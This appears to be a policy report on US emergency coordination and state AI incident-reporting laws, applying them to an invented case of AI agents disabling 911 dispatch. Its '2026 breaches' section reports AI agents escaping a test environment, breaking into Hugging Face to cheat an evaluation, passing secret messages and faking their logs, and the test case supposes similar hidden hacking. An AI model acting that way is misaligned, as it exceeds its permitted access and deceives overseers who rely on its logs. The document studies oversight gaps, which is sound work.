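# State Emergency Agencies and Federal–State Coordination in AI Incidents

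## How American emergencies are run, and what an AI incident adds

Every American state has an emergency management agency, which coordinates preparation and response and requests federal help on the governor's behalf. These agencies usually deal with floods, fires and storms. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required companies that train the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to that state's agency, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A state office may therefore hear of a dangerous AI failure before any federal office does. County officials may be dealing with the damage even earlier, without knowing that AI was involved. To coordinate their response, local, state and federal governments would have to rely largely on the arrangements they already use for hurricanes and chemical spills.

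### From the county to Washington

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) describes American disaster response as a "bottom up" system. A mayor or other local official leads the response in a community. If local services run short, the community turns to its neighbours and voluntary organisations, and then to the state, where the governor leads. The governor asks the president for federal help only if the state also has more than it can handle, and the president may refuse.

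At the scene, responders use the Incident Command System. One incident commander sets the objectives, and staff under that person handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. The first fire officer to arrive at a small fire may fill every role, while a large fire may require hundreds of people. Where several agencies have authority over the same event, their commanders form a unified command and agree on common objectives. *Course Overview*, training material on the national response plan from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help, stresses that each agency keeps charge of its own people. Incident command is part of the National Incident Management System, a wider set of common terms and procedures. FEMA intends the system for every incident "from traffic accidents to major disasters", a scope that does not exclude incidents caused by AI. Federal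 departments must use it too, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) traces that department's duty to a statute and a presidential directive.

A state emergency management agency mostly coordinates. In a major disaster, Cal OES directs local, state and federal resources and acts as California's agent in securing federal help, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget included 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the office, $2.4 billion of it for grants and disaster funding. Cal OES also oversees the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it already has some capacity in computer security.

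FEMA plays a similar role at the federal level. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it as a sort of "concierge" to the federal government's resources. Much of its work follows a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid. But FEMA can also coordinate a federal response without a declaration, and it deployed that way eleven times in 2022 and 2023. This matters for AI incidents because a software failure may not fit the Act's definitions. As an exception to the bottom-up order, the federal government may lead from the start where the Constitution or a federal statute gives it the main responsibility. Examples are when the damage is to federal property, or when terrorists are responsible and the FBI takes charge of law enforcement.

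The federal role in this sequence is changing. In May 2026, a council that President Trump had set up to review FEMA proposed moving more responsibility to states and localities (National League of Cities, *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy*, 2026). *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026), citing Politico, reports that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state emergency managers in October that every state must hold "appropriate financial reserves" so that recovery can start without waiting for a federal declaration. He added that changes could begin within six months. At the time, the administration had not publicly announced any changes and was still approving aid for weather disasters.

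An AI incident would draw on the same staff and reserves as a flood, and many states are poorly placed to take on more. Texas pays $37 million of the $1.9 billion in its emergency response budget for 2027, about 2 percent, and federal money covers the rest, according to the state's emergency management chief in Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). A FEMA report quoted by the news site Common Dreams in *'Batshit Insane'* describes state disaster agencies as "typically understaffed and underfunded". FEMA employees who spoke to NPR for *He tried to eliminate FEMA* (2026) no longer feared the agency would be abolished, but they said its recovery offices were still short of people.

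### States of emergency and mutual aid

A state of emergency is a governor's formal declaration that makes extra legal powers, money and personnel available within a state. The specifics depend on that state's statutes. The declaration is separate from one by the president, and it gives the governor no authority over people or companies in other states.

A state can get help from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), but only after its governor has declared an emergency or disaster, according to the compact's website. All 50 states, Washington, D.C., and four island territories, including Puerto Rico and Guam, have enacted the compact as law. Its text, in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-321* (1996), covers a "technological hazard" and a "man-made disaster" as well as natural disasters, so a large software failure should fit without an amendment.

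The emergency management agency in the stricken state makes the request, by telephone if necessary, and confirms it in writing within thirty days. It has to describe the service it needs, the people and equipment, how long it will need them, and a place and time for the helpers to assemble. Once the two states agree on the mission and its estimated cost, the terms bind them legally. Several further rules remove the usual obstacles to lending staff:

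- The helpers stay under their own leaders, while the receiving state has operational control, meaning that it directs the work.
- A professional licence from the home state holds in the receiving state, subject to any limits its governor sets.
- For liability purposes the helpers count as agents of the receiving state. They are safe from suit over acts in good faith, which excludes gross negligence and recklessness.
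- The receiving state reimburses the costs, unless the helping state chooses to bear them.

A helping state may also hold back whatever it needs for its own reasonable protection. A state a thousand miles inland rarely needs to do this during a hurricane, but the provision could matter much more when a threat spreads through software that both states use.

### Incident, emergency and breach

Different officials are responsible for AI incidents, AI emergencies and breaches of AI laws, but public discussion often conflates the three.

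*Name it to tame it*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes a definition of an AI incident that many governments could share: an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, certain legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so a medical chatbot that injures one patient has produced an AI incident. An event that could have caused harm but did not is an "AI hazard". Legislatures write their own categories for reporting, such as the "critical safety incident" in SB 53.

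An AI emergency is an event that exceeds the normal capacity of the government that has to deal with it. A failure that overwhelms a rural county may be routine for the state. Published accounts tend to set a higher threshold. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* would reserve the term for severe cross-border harm that exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) deals with national security threats and the federal government's readiness for them. A county's inability to dispatch an ambulance would fall below both thresholds, so neither is much use to a state emergency manager. However, the first paper's definition would apply even when AI is only a suspected cause, and that provision is worth keeping at every level of government because callers need an ambulance before anyone knows why the dispatch system failed.

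State attorneys general usually enforce AI laws. A developer can break one without harming anybody, for instance by filing a report late, and harm can occur even when the developer has followed every rule. Breaches and harms overlap under the OECD's wording, which counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights as harms in themselves. Unlawful discrimination by an AI hiring tool is therefore an incident, but a late filing is not.

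California's budget papers divide the work of carrying out SB 53 between Cal OES and the state Department of Justice. The governor proposed two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES, which would set up the channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice. Cal OES can help a county restore telephone service without first establishing that a developer broke the law.

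### Where AI strains the arrangements

Emergency planning assumes that damage happens in a particular place. States in the compact agree to help warn communities "adjacent to or crossing the state boundaries", which makes sense for a wildfire. In an AI incident, the developer may be in one state, the servers in another, and the victims in a dozen more, connected only by a common supplier. No governor would then have authority over the whole event. This problem is not unique to AI, since pandemics and ransomware have crossed state lines in much the same way.

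A less familiar problem in an AI incident is that only the developer may know the cause. When a chemical plant leaks, firefighters can see where the cloud is coming from and ask the operator what was in the tank. A county clerk whose screen freezes cannot tell whether the cause is a bad update, a criminal attack, or an AI system that a distant company is training. The records that would identify the cause may be held by that company's engineers, who don't belong to any emergency service. The compact lets a state borrow people from almost any discipline, including 911 call-takers, but only through another state, not directly from a company.

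An AI incident could also strain this system by spreading quickly. Forecasters can often predict where a flood will be tomorrow, but a fault in shared software may reach every customer within hours. In the bottom-up sequence, each level of government turns to the next when it runs short, and a dozen states might run short on the same day. Legal formalities would probably not cause the longest delays, since a state can request aid under the compact by telephone. Officials would probably lose more time finding out what had happened and finding a state able and willing to spare its technicians when its own systems might be hit next.

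Much of a state's 911 system can depend on one company. California has roughly 450 dispatch centres, which handle over 25 million calls a year, and it is moving them to an internet-based network. State senate budget staff pointed to Pennsylvania's statewide outage of July 2025 and warned that the failure of a single vendor "could still be a concern" in California. The concern is greatest during an interim period when some centres will rely on the same vendor for both their main and backup systems. The warning was not about AI, but an AI system that broke into such a vendor would have access to the same weak point.

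According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), no existing resource systematically matches a wide range of plausible AI scenarios to the capabilities governments would need in response. A single worked case cannot fill that gap, but it can show which existing rules work.

### The test case

The following events are invented.

A developer in San Francisco is training AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The training runs on servers in Texas. The agents break into a company that supplies software to local governments. Local offices and 911 dispatch systems in 12 states fail for nine days. Losses total $300 million, including $60 million in California and $6 million in Vermont. No deaths are known until day 20, when officials link one to the failure.

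Vermont's loss is a tenth of California's in dollars, but it is a little over $9 per resident, compared with about $1.50 in California. The death comes to light after officials have made most of their early decisions. Under the OECD's definition, the event becomes an AI incident no later than the moment the dispatch systems fail, because critical infrastructure is then down. It is also an emergency for a county that cannot send out its ambulances. The outage alone does not establish whether anyone has broken an AI law.

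The case raises these questions:

- Must the developer report the break-in to California, and how soon, given that the agents were still in training?
- If other states and federal bodies want a report on the same events, will one report do for all of them?
- Which federal body leads?
- How would a warning get from San Francisco to a dispatch centre in Vermont?
- Do these events count in law as a disaster, and who pays?
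- Would the methods that states have used against ransomware work here?
- Can California's governor order the developer to stop, or the governor of Texas have the servers switched off?
- What could the attorneys general of the 12 states do within the nine days?
- What part would state utility regulators play if the failure spread to power or telephone networks?
- How would 911 centres cope if the agents also placed false emergency calls?
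- Could a federal law remove the states' role altogether?
- Would Canada, Australia, Germany or the United Kingdom divide the work differently?
- What changes, legally or in practice, once officials learn of the death on day 20?

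## What California requires developers to report

Three sections of California's Business and Professions Code, 22757.11 to 22757.13, determine whether the developer in the test case must tell the state about the break-in. These sections, added by SB 53, require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, usually within 15 days. Most of the definition covers only events that have already caused death, injury or enormous loss, and state officials concluded that the best-known AI breach of 2026 fell outside it.

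### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An event involving such a model is a critical safety incident if it takes one of four forms:

- Someone without authorisation gets into, alters or copies out the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), and death or bodily injury results.
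- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation whose purpose is to elicit it does not count.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful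 human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

It is unclear how much harm makes a catastrophic risk "materialise". The natural reading is that the losses themselves must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. A broader reading would also include smaller losses from an event that could foreseeably have reached that scale, and the Act directs courts to interpret it liberally. Most people seem to assume the narrow reading. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as setting a high bar for reports.

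Only the deception part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed. The Act's whistleblower provisions define the same term slightly more broadly and include a model theft that damages only property. This broader definition affects which employees the Act protects but does not add to what a developer must report.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Recipient |
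|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | 15 days after discovering it | Cal OES |
| Disclose a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | 24 hours after discovering the risk | An appropriate authority |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES |
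| Summarise the incidents reviewed, without naming companies | Cal OES | Every year from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |

An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. An emergency manager would also want to know where the damage is, whether it is continuing, and which engineer to call. The statute does not list these details, although its list appears to be a minimum and Cal OES could ask for more. A developer that learns something new after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

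The developer must make the 24-hour disclosure to only one authority, and can choose any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and suits the nature of the incident. The Act does not explain why the disclosure need not go to Cal OES, but one sensible reason would be speed. If a model were interfering with equipment at a hospital, the police or the county emergency office could act sooner than an office in Sacramento. The Act leaves unclear whether this disclosure replaces the 15-day report to Cal OES, so a cautious developer would make both.

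This urgent duty applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four parts of that definition require harm to have occurred. A developer that discovers its model is about to hurt someone for the first time therefore has no duty under SB 53 to warn anybody, unless the model has deceived the developer in the way the Act describes. Other laws might require a warning.

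The quarterly summaries cover a company's own use of its models, which can begin long before the public has access to them. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to submit them. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review what developers submit, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. If a county technician reported a suspicion that an AI system had disabled a dispatch centre, Cal OES would not have to review the report.

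Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption may also make companies more candid, but it prevents journalists and researchers from checking who has filed. The annual summaries will only partly remedy this, since they must be anonymous and aggregated. With so few companies covered, Cal OES may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the summaries anonymous.

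A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The same maximum applies if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Cities and counties cannot fill this gap with their own ordinances, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

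Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The objection applies especially to incident reports, because a breach inside a company's own test system may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

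### What Cal OES does with a report

Cal OES must review developers' reports and restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It may send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of California's. The Act does not require it to investigate, reply to the developer, warn anyone or act by any deadline.

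Nothing in SB 53 allows Cal OES, even after it receives a report, to order a developer to halt a model, hand over its logs or lend engineers to a county. The office can ask, and a company in the middle of a crisis may well agree, but refusing would not break the reporting rules.

Developers and the public submit reports through the same secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website, links to the portal. The page also offers California's public bodies free membership of MS-ISAC, a network that passes cyber threat information among state and local governments. The centre that receives AI reports therefore already deals with many of the local offices that an AI incident might affect.

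The two positions in the governor's budget proposal are almost the only public evidence of how many people work on these reports. The portal page doesn't give staffing figures or the number of reports received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

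### Whether an emergency agency should receive the reports

An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version also set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths. The final law lowered the threshold and changed the recipient.

An emergency agency is preferable for practical reasons. It normally has staff on duty at night and at weekends, is used to handling confidential information about threats, and knows whom to call in each county. A developer's lawyers may also be less guarded with an office that does not sue companies, although this advantage is limited because Cal OES may forward reports to other state agencies, presumably including the Department of Justice.

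The main objections concern expertise and authority. Judging whether a model has deceived its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" takes specialist knowledge of AI, and two new employees would not provide much of it. Cal OES is also not a regulator, and it has no inspectors in AI companies and no power under SB 53 to demand the evidence needed to challenge a developer's account.

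The deadlines also weaken the case for Cal OES. An office does not need staff around the clock to receive reports that developers have 15 days to file, and developers can send disclosures that require an immediate response to another agency. The best remaining argument for Cal OES is its connection to local responders, but under the current rules that connection would often help only after the worst of an incident was over.

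The long deadline is easier to defend if the purpose of SB 53 is to gather evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, takes this view of the law. It argues that governments risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose what they know and letting government bodies verify it. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES.

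The Carnegie report advises California to treat triage, the sorting of incident information by importance and urgency, as one of the basic design choices of the law's first years, and predicts that those early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for a long time. Triage matters even more for an emergency agency than for a research body. A report of a model that misled its developer last month can wait for a specialist, but one that mentions a failing dispatch system should reach a duty officer at once, even if nobody yet knows whether it meets the legal definition. The statutory form makes triage harder because filers must explain why an incident qualifies but need not say whether anyone is still in danger.

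### The breaches of 2026

The clearest test of the definition so far began in the summer of 2026 with an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI believed the test environment was isolated, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

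According to OpenAI's preliminary report, as described in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models used an unknown flaw in an intermediary server for software packages to reach the internet. They then combined other vulnerabilities with login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were seeking information that would help them cheat in the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

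Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, gave more detail in late August. According to Mission Local's account of their findings, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

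Most of the definition does not fit these events. No account of the breach mentions a death or injury, or losses anywhere near $1 billion, so the parts on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply. If the narrow reading is right, the part on catastrophic harm does not apply either, even though the agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is the kind of conduct the Act lists under catastrophic risk.

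Whether the incident counts as reportable deception is less clear. Agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. The exception for evaluations may not help OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and this test was designed to measure hacking ability. It is harder to determine whether the conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents jointly attacked an outside company, or that it did not, because they were pursuing a narrow goal, did limited damage, and showed nothing about the risk of mass casualties. The Act gives no guidance on how to measure the increase.

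Cal OES concluded that there was no duty to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs, which are the strongest public evidence that the deception limb applied. The quoted part of the later statement does not address that evidence. Cal OES's conclusion therefore indicates how it reads the law, but does not settle whether the breach was reportable, and no court has ruled on the question.

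If the breach qualified, OpenAI's report was due by 5 August at the latest, counting from the day the breach became public. There is no public record that OpenAI filed a report, whether required or voluntary, but the reports are confidential, so no one outside the state government can rule it out. OpenAI said it had notified the affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but the statement does not mention Cal OES.

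Other breaches that year raise the same problem, though less is known about them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Meta has also disclosed that its agents accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local describes all of these incidents and concludes that SB 53 did not cover them. It lists no such breach by a Google model. None of the accounts mentions an injury or a catastrophic loss, so only the deception limb could apply. Too little is public about how the models behaved towards their developers to tell whether it did. There is also no public record of a report to Cal OES about any of these incidents.

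In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, even though it was not a reportable incident. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. He also complained that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*.

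### Applying the definition to the test case

The developer in the test case cannot avoid SB 53 simply because its agents are still in training. The Act covers companies that have only begun to train a frontier model, and it does not limit critical safety incidents to models that the public can use. There may be a gap early in training, because a model becomes a "frontier model" only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations. A breach by a partly trained system below that figure might not count, even though the Act covers its developer. The developer probably could not rely on this gap, because agents are usually built on a model that a company has already trained, and the Act counts the computing used for both stages. The servers' location in Texas does not affect the definition.

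Before day 20, the developer probably has no duty to report. It has lost control of its agents, but nobody knows of a death or injury. Losses of $300 million are less than a third of the $1 billion threshold. Two arguments point the other way:

- A nine-day failure of 911 dispatch in 12 states could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. On the broad reading of "materialise", the losses that have already occurred would then make the event reportable.
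- The agents may have hidden their activity from the developer. If so, the deception limb could apply as soon as the developer found out, but only the developer has the logs that would show it.

Neither argument is strong enough to guarantee a report. The 24-hour rule does not apply even though the outage puts lives at risk every hour. A single known injury caused by the loss of control would change this. If a county told the developer on day 2 that a patient had been injured because an ambulance came late, there would arguably be both a critical safety incident and an imminent risk to others, and the developer would have to notify an appropriate authority within a day.

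The death that officials identify on day 20 probably brings the event within the definition, but the developer could dispute causation because the link is indirect. Its agents disabled the software, the failure delayed an ambulance, and the delay led to the death. The loss-of-control part of the definition requires that the loss of control "caus[e]" the death, whereas other parts of the Act use the looser phrase "materially contribute". A court that interpreted the law liberally would probably accept the indirect link, but the text does not make this certain.

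If the developer learns of the link on day 20, its report is due on day 35, more than three weeks after the dispatch systems started working again. The 24-hour rule would probably not apply, because the danger would have passed. Cal OES would receive a useful record of the failure, but far too late to help a county keep its ambulances moving. To help in time, it would have to learn of the outage much earlier through ordinary emergency channels.

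### Proposals to widen reporting

In August 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger California law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget. The Hugging Face breach fits this description almost exactly. But the passage Engadget quotes covers only monitoring, so a company could comply with it and still have nothing it must report to Cal OES.

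On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations in consultation with Cal OES, and they appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

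The state cannot use SB 53's annual review to widen the definition of "critical safety incident". From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies have to report. Newsom's spokesperson defended the law to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Legislature would have to address the meaning of "critical safety incident" separately.

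Removing the injury requirement for loss of control would make both the Hugging Face breach and the test case reportable. It would also produce many more reports, some about minor escapes from test environments, and Cal OES would need more specialists to sort them. The reports would not arrive any sooner unless the Legislature also shortened the deadline or extended the 24-hour rule to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In the test case, a developer that discovered the break-in on day 1 could still wait until day 16 to tell Cal OES, a week after the outage had ended.

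## When several governments want the same report

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A developer whose model has done serious harm may then owe reports on the same events to three states, and a federal rule on cyber incidents could soon add a fourth government. Critics call the result a "patchwork", a word that can refer to any of three problems:

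- **Duplication:** a company has to send the same facts to more than one office. This mostly costs staff time.
- **Divergence:** the laws have different triggers or deadlines, so a company may owe a report in one state before it owes one in another, or owe only one of them. It can still comply with all the laws by following the strictest.
- **True conflict:** obeying one law means breaking another, as would happen if one state required a company to publish a report and another forbade it. Extra effort by the company cannot solve this, so a legislature or court has to.

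### How the three state laws compare

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a critical safety incident in the same four parts as SB 53, almost word for word. All three use the same computing threshold for a frontier developer and the same revenue threshold for a large one, but they differ in their reporting rules.

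| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Any frontier developer |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | Learning enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred |
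| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Type of recipient | Emergency agency | Financial regulator | Emergency agency and state law office |
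| Public records law | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Maximum civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York chose its shorter deadline deliberately. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders insisted on 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 aligned much of the rest of the Act with SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline.

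These laws overlap and differ in places, but their reporting rules do not conflict. A developer that sends one report to all four offices within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief meets every ordinary deadline. All four offices also require nearly the same contents. The public records exemptions apply to the offices that hold the reports, so filing in Illinois does not stop a developer from giving California the same information. New York and Illinois also state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

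A true conflict could still arise if the federal government classified details of an incident. The developer might then have to break federal secrecy law to explain to a state office why the event qualified. The three statutes allow developers to redact the documents they publish but have no matching provision for incident reports.

Which office receives a report affects what happens next. New York's office can draw on the department's experience of supervising companies, but a county whose dispatch system has failed is unlikely to call a financial regulator first. Illinois sends reports to its emergency agency and its attorney general at the same time, whereas California's legislators chose between the two. The drawback of Illinois's approach is that companies may be less candid when their reports also go to an office that can sue them.

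Unlike SB 53, both newer laws also require large frontier developers to file a statement naming a main contact and two alternates, whose job includes answering government inquiries. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The filing matters to emergency managers because the state would have a name and a number before an incident, although the contacts need not be engineers or be available at night.

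### The federal cyber reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The law will require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The deadline is 72 hours after a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours after it pays a ransom.

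These duties do not yet apply, because CISA's final rule is not in force. The agency proposed a version in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for the final rule, and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies.

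The rule would probably cover a large AI developer. According to the National Law Review, it will generally apply to companies above the federal small-business size limits in any of 16 critical sectors, including information technology. Its scope could still change. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that industry and members of Congress objected to the breadth of the 2024 proposal, and that CISA's response is unknown.

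Even a developer that the rule covers might have nothing to report when its own agents attack someone else. The duty to report falls on a company that *experiences* an incident, meaning one that jeopardises an information system or the data on it without lawful authority. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would be the victim and would probably have to tell CISA within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The federal rule would be broader here than the state laws, which require a death or injury. If the developer's agents broke into another company's systems, the duty would fall most clearly on the company they attacked. Agents escaping a test environment arguably also jeopardise the developer's own systems, but the rule was not written with that case in mind.

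CISA would therefore often receive a report that describes the damage but not the cause. A software supplier can describe what intruders did on its servers, but it may not know that the intruders were AI agents or whose agents they were.

The federal government has tried to limit duplication among its own agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A company may be able to skip the CISA report if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. That exception is for reports to federal agencies, so a report to Cal OES would presumably not count.

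### The test case under all four laws

If the test case happened in early December 2026, only one of these four reporting duties, California's, would be in force. The timeline below instead assumes that it happens later in 2027, after CISA's rule has taken effect in roughly the form lawyers expect. It also assumes that the software supplier detects the intrusion on day 1, and that the developer learns on day 2 that its agents are responsible and hears of the death on day 20.

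| Day | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dispatch systems fail | None |
| 4 | Outage continues | Supplier to CISA, if the rule covers the supplier |
| 5 | Outage continues | Developer to New York and Illinois, if the facts it knew on day 2 supported a reasonable belief that someone had been hurt |
| 9 | Service returns | None |
| 20 | Officials link a death to the outage | None |
| 23 | Recovery | Developer to New York and Illinois, if it has not already reported |
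| 35 | Recovery | Developer to Cal OES |

The biggest uncertainty is whether New York and Illinois receive a report on day 5 or day 23. Their laws use a "reasonable belief" standard, so the developer does not need to know of a particular victim. By day 2 it knows that its agents have disabled 911 dispatch across 12 states, and an attorney general could argue that this was reason enough to believe somebody had already been injured. The developer could reply that dispatchers were coping with telephones and paper, and that injury was likely but had not necessarily occurred. The attorney general's argument would grow stronger with each day of the outage. The standard could therefore bring a report forward by weeks, compared with 12 days from the shorter deadline alone.

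The same standard would matter if the agents had hidden their activity. A developer that found signs of falsified logs might have to report before finishing its investigation if the signs also pointed to a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's law might not apply. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and the developer and its servers are elsewhere. If the developer has not released the model, whether the law applies depends on what the agents did. If they entered systems in New York, they were arguably operating there. The developer may not have to report to New York if it was not among the 12 states. The reporting section of the Illinois law has no such geographic limit.

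On this timeline, California, the developer's home state, receives a report last. The developer is free to send Cal OES a copy on day 5 or day 23, and a sensible lawyer would probably advise it, since the company would gain little by making California wait for a document that two other states already had. None of these four laws requires the developer to tell Vermont anything. But New York's office may, at its discretion, forward reports to "other governmental entities," which seems broad enough to include Vermont's emergency agency.

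The 24-hour disclosure could be simpler to make than the ordinary reports. None of the three state laws requires that it go to a state authority, so a single call to the FBI might satisfy all three. But the newer laws share SB 53's weakness, in that the duty to disclose seldom applies before somebody has been hurt.

### Federal equivalence

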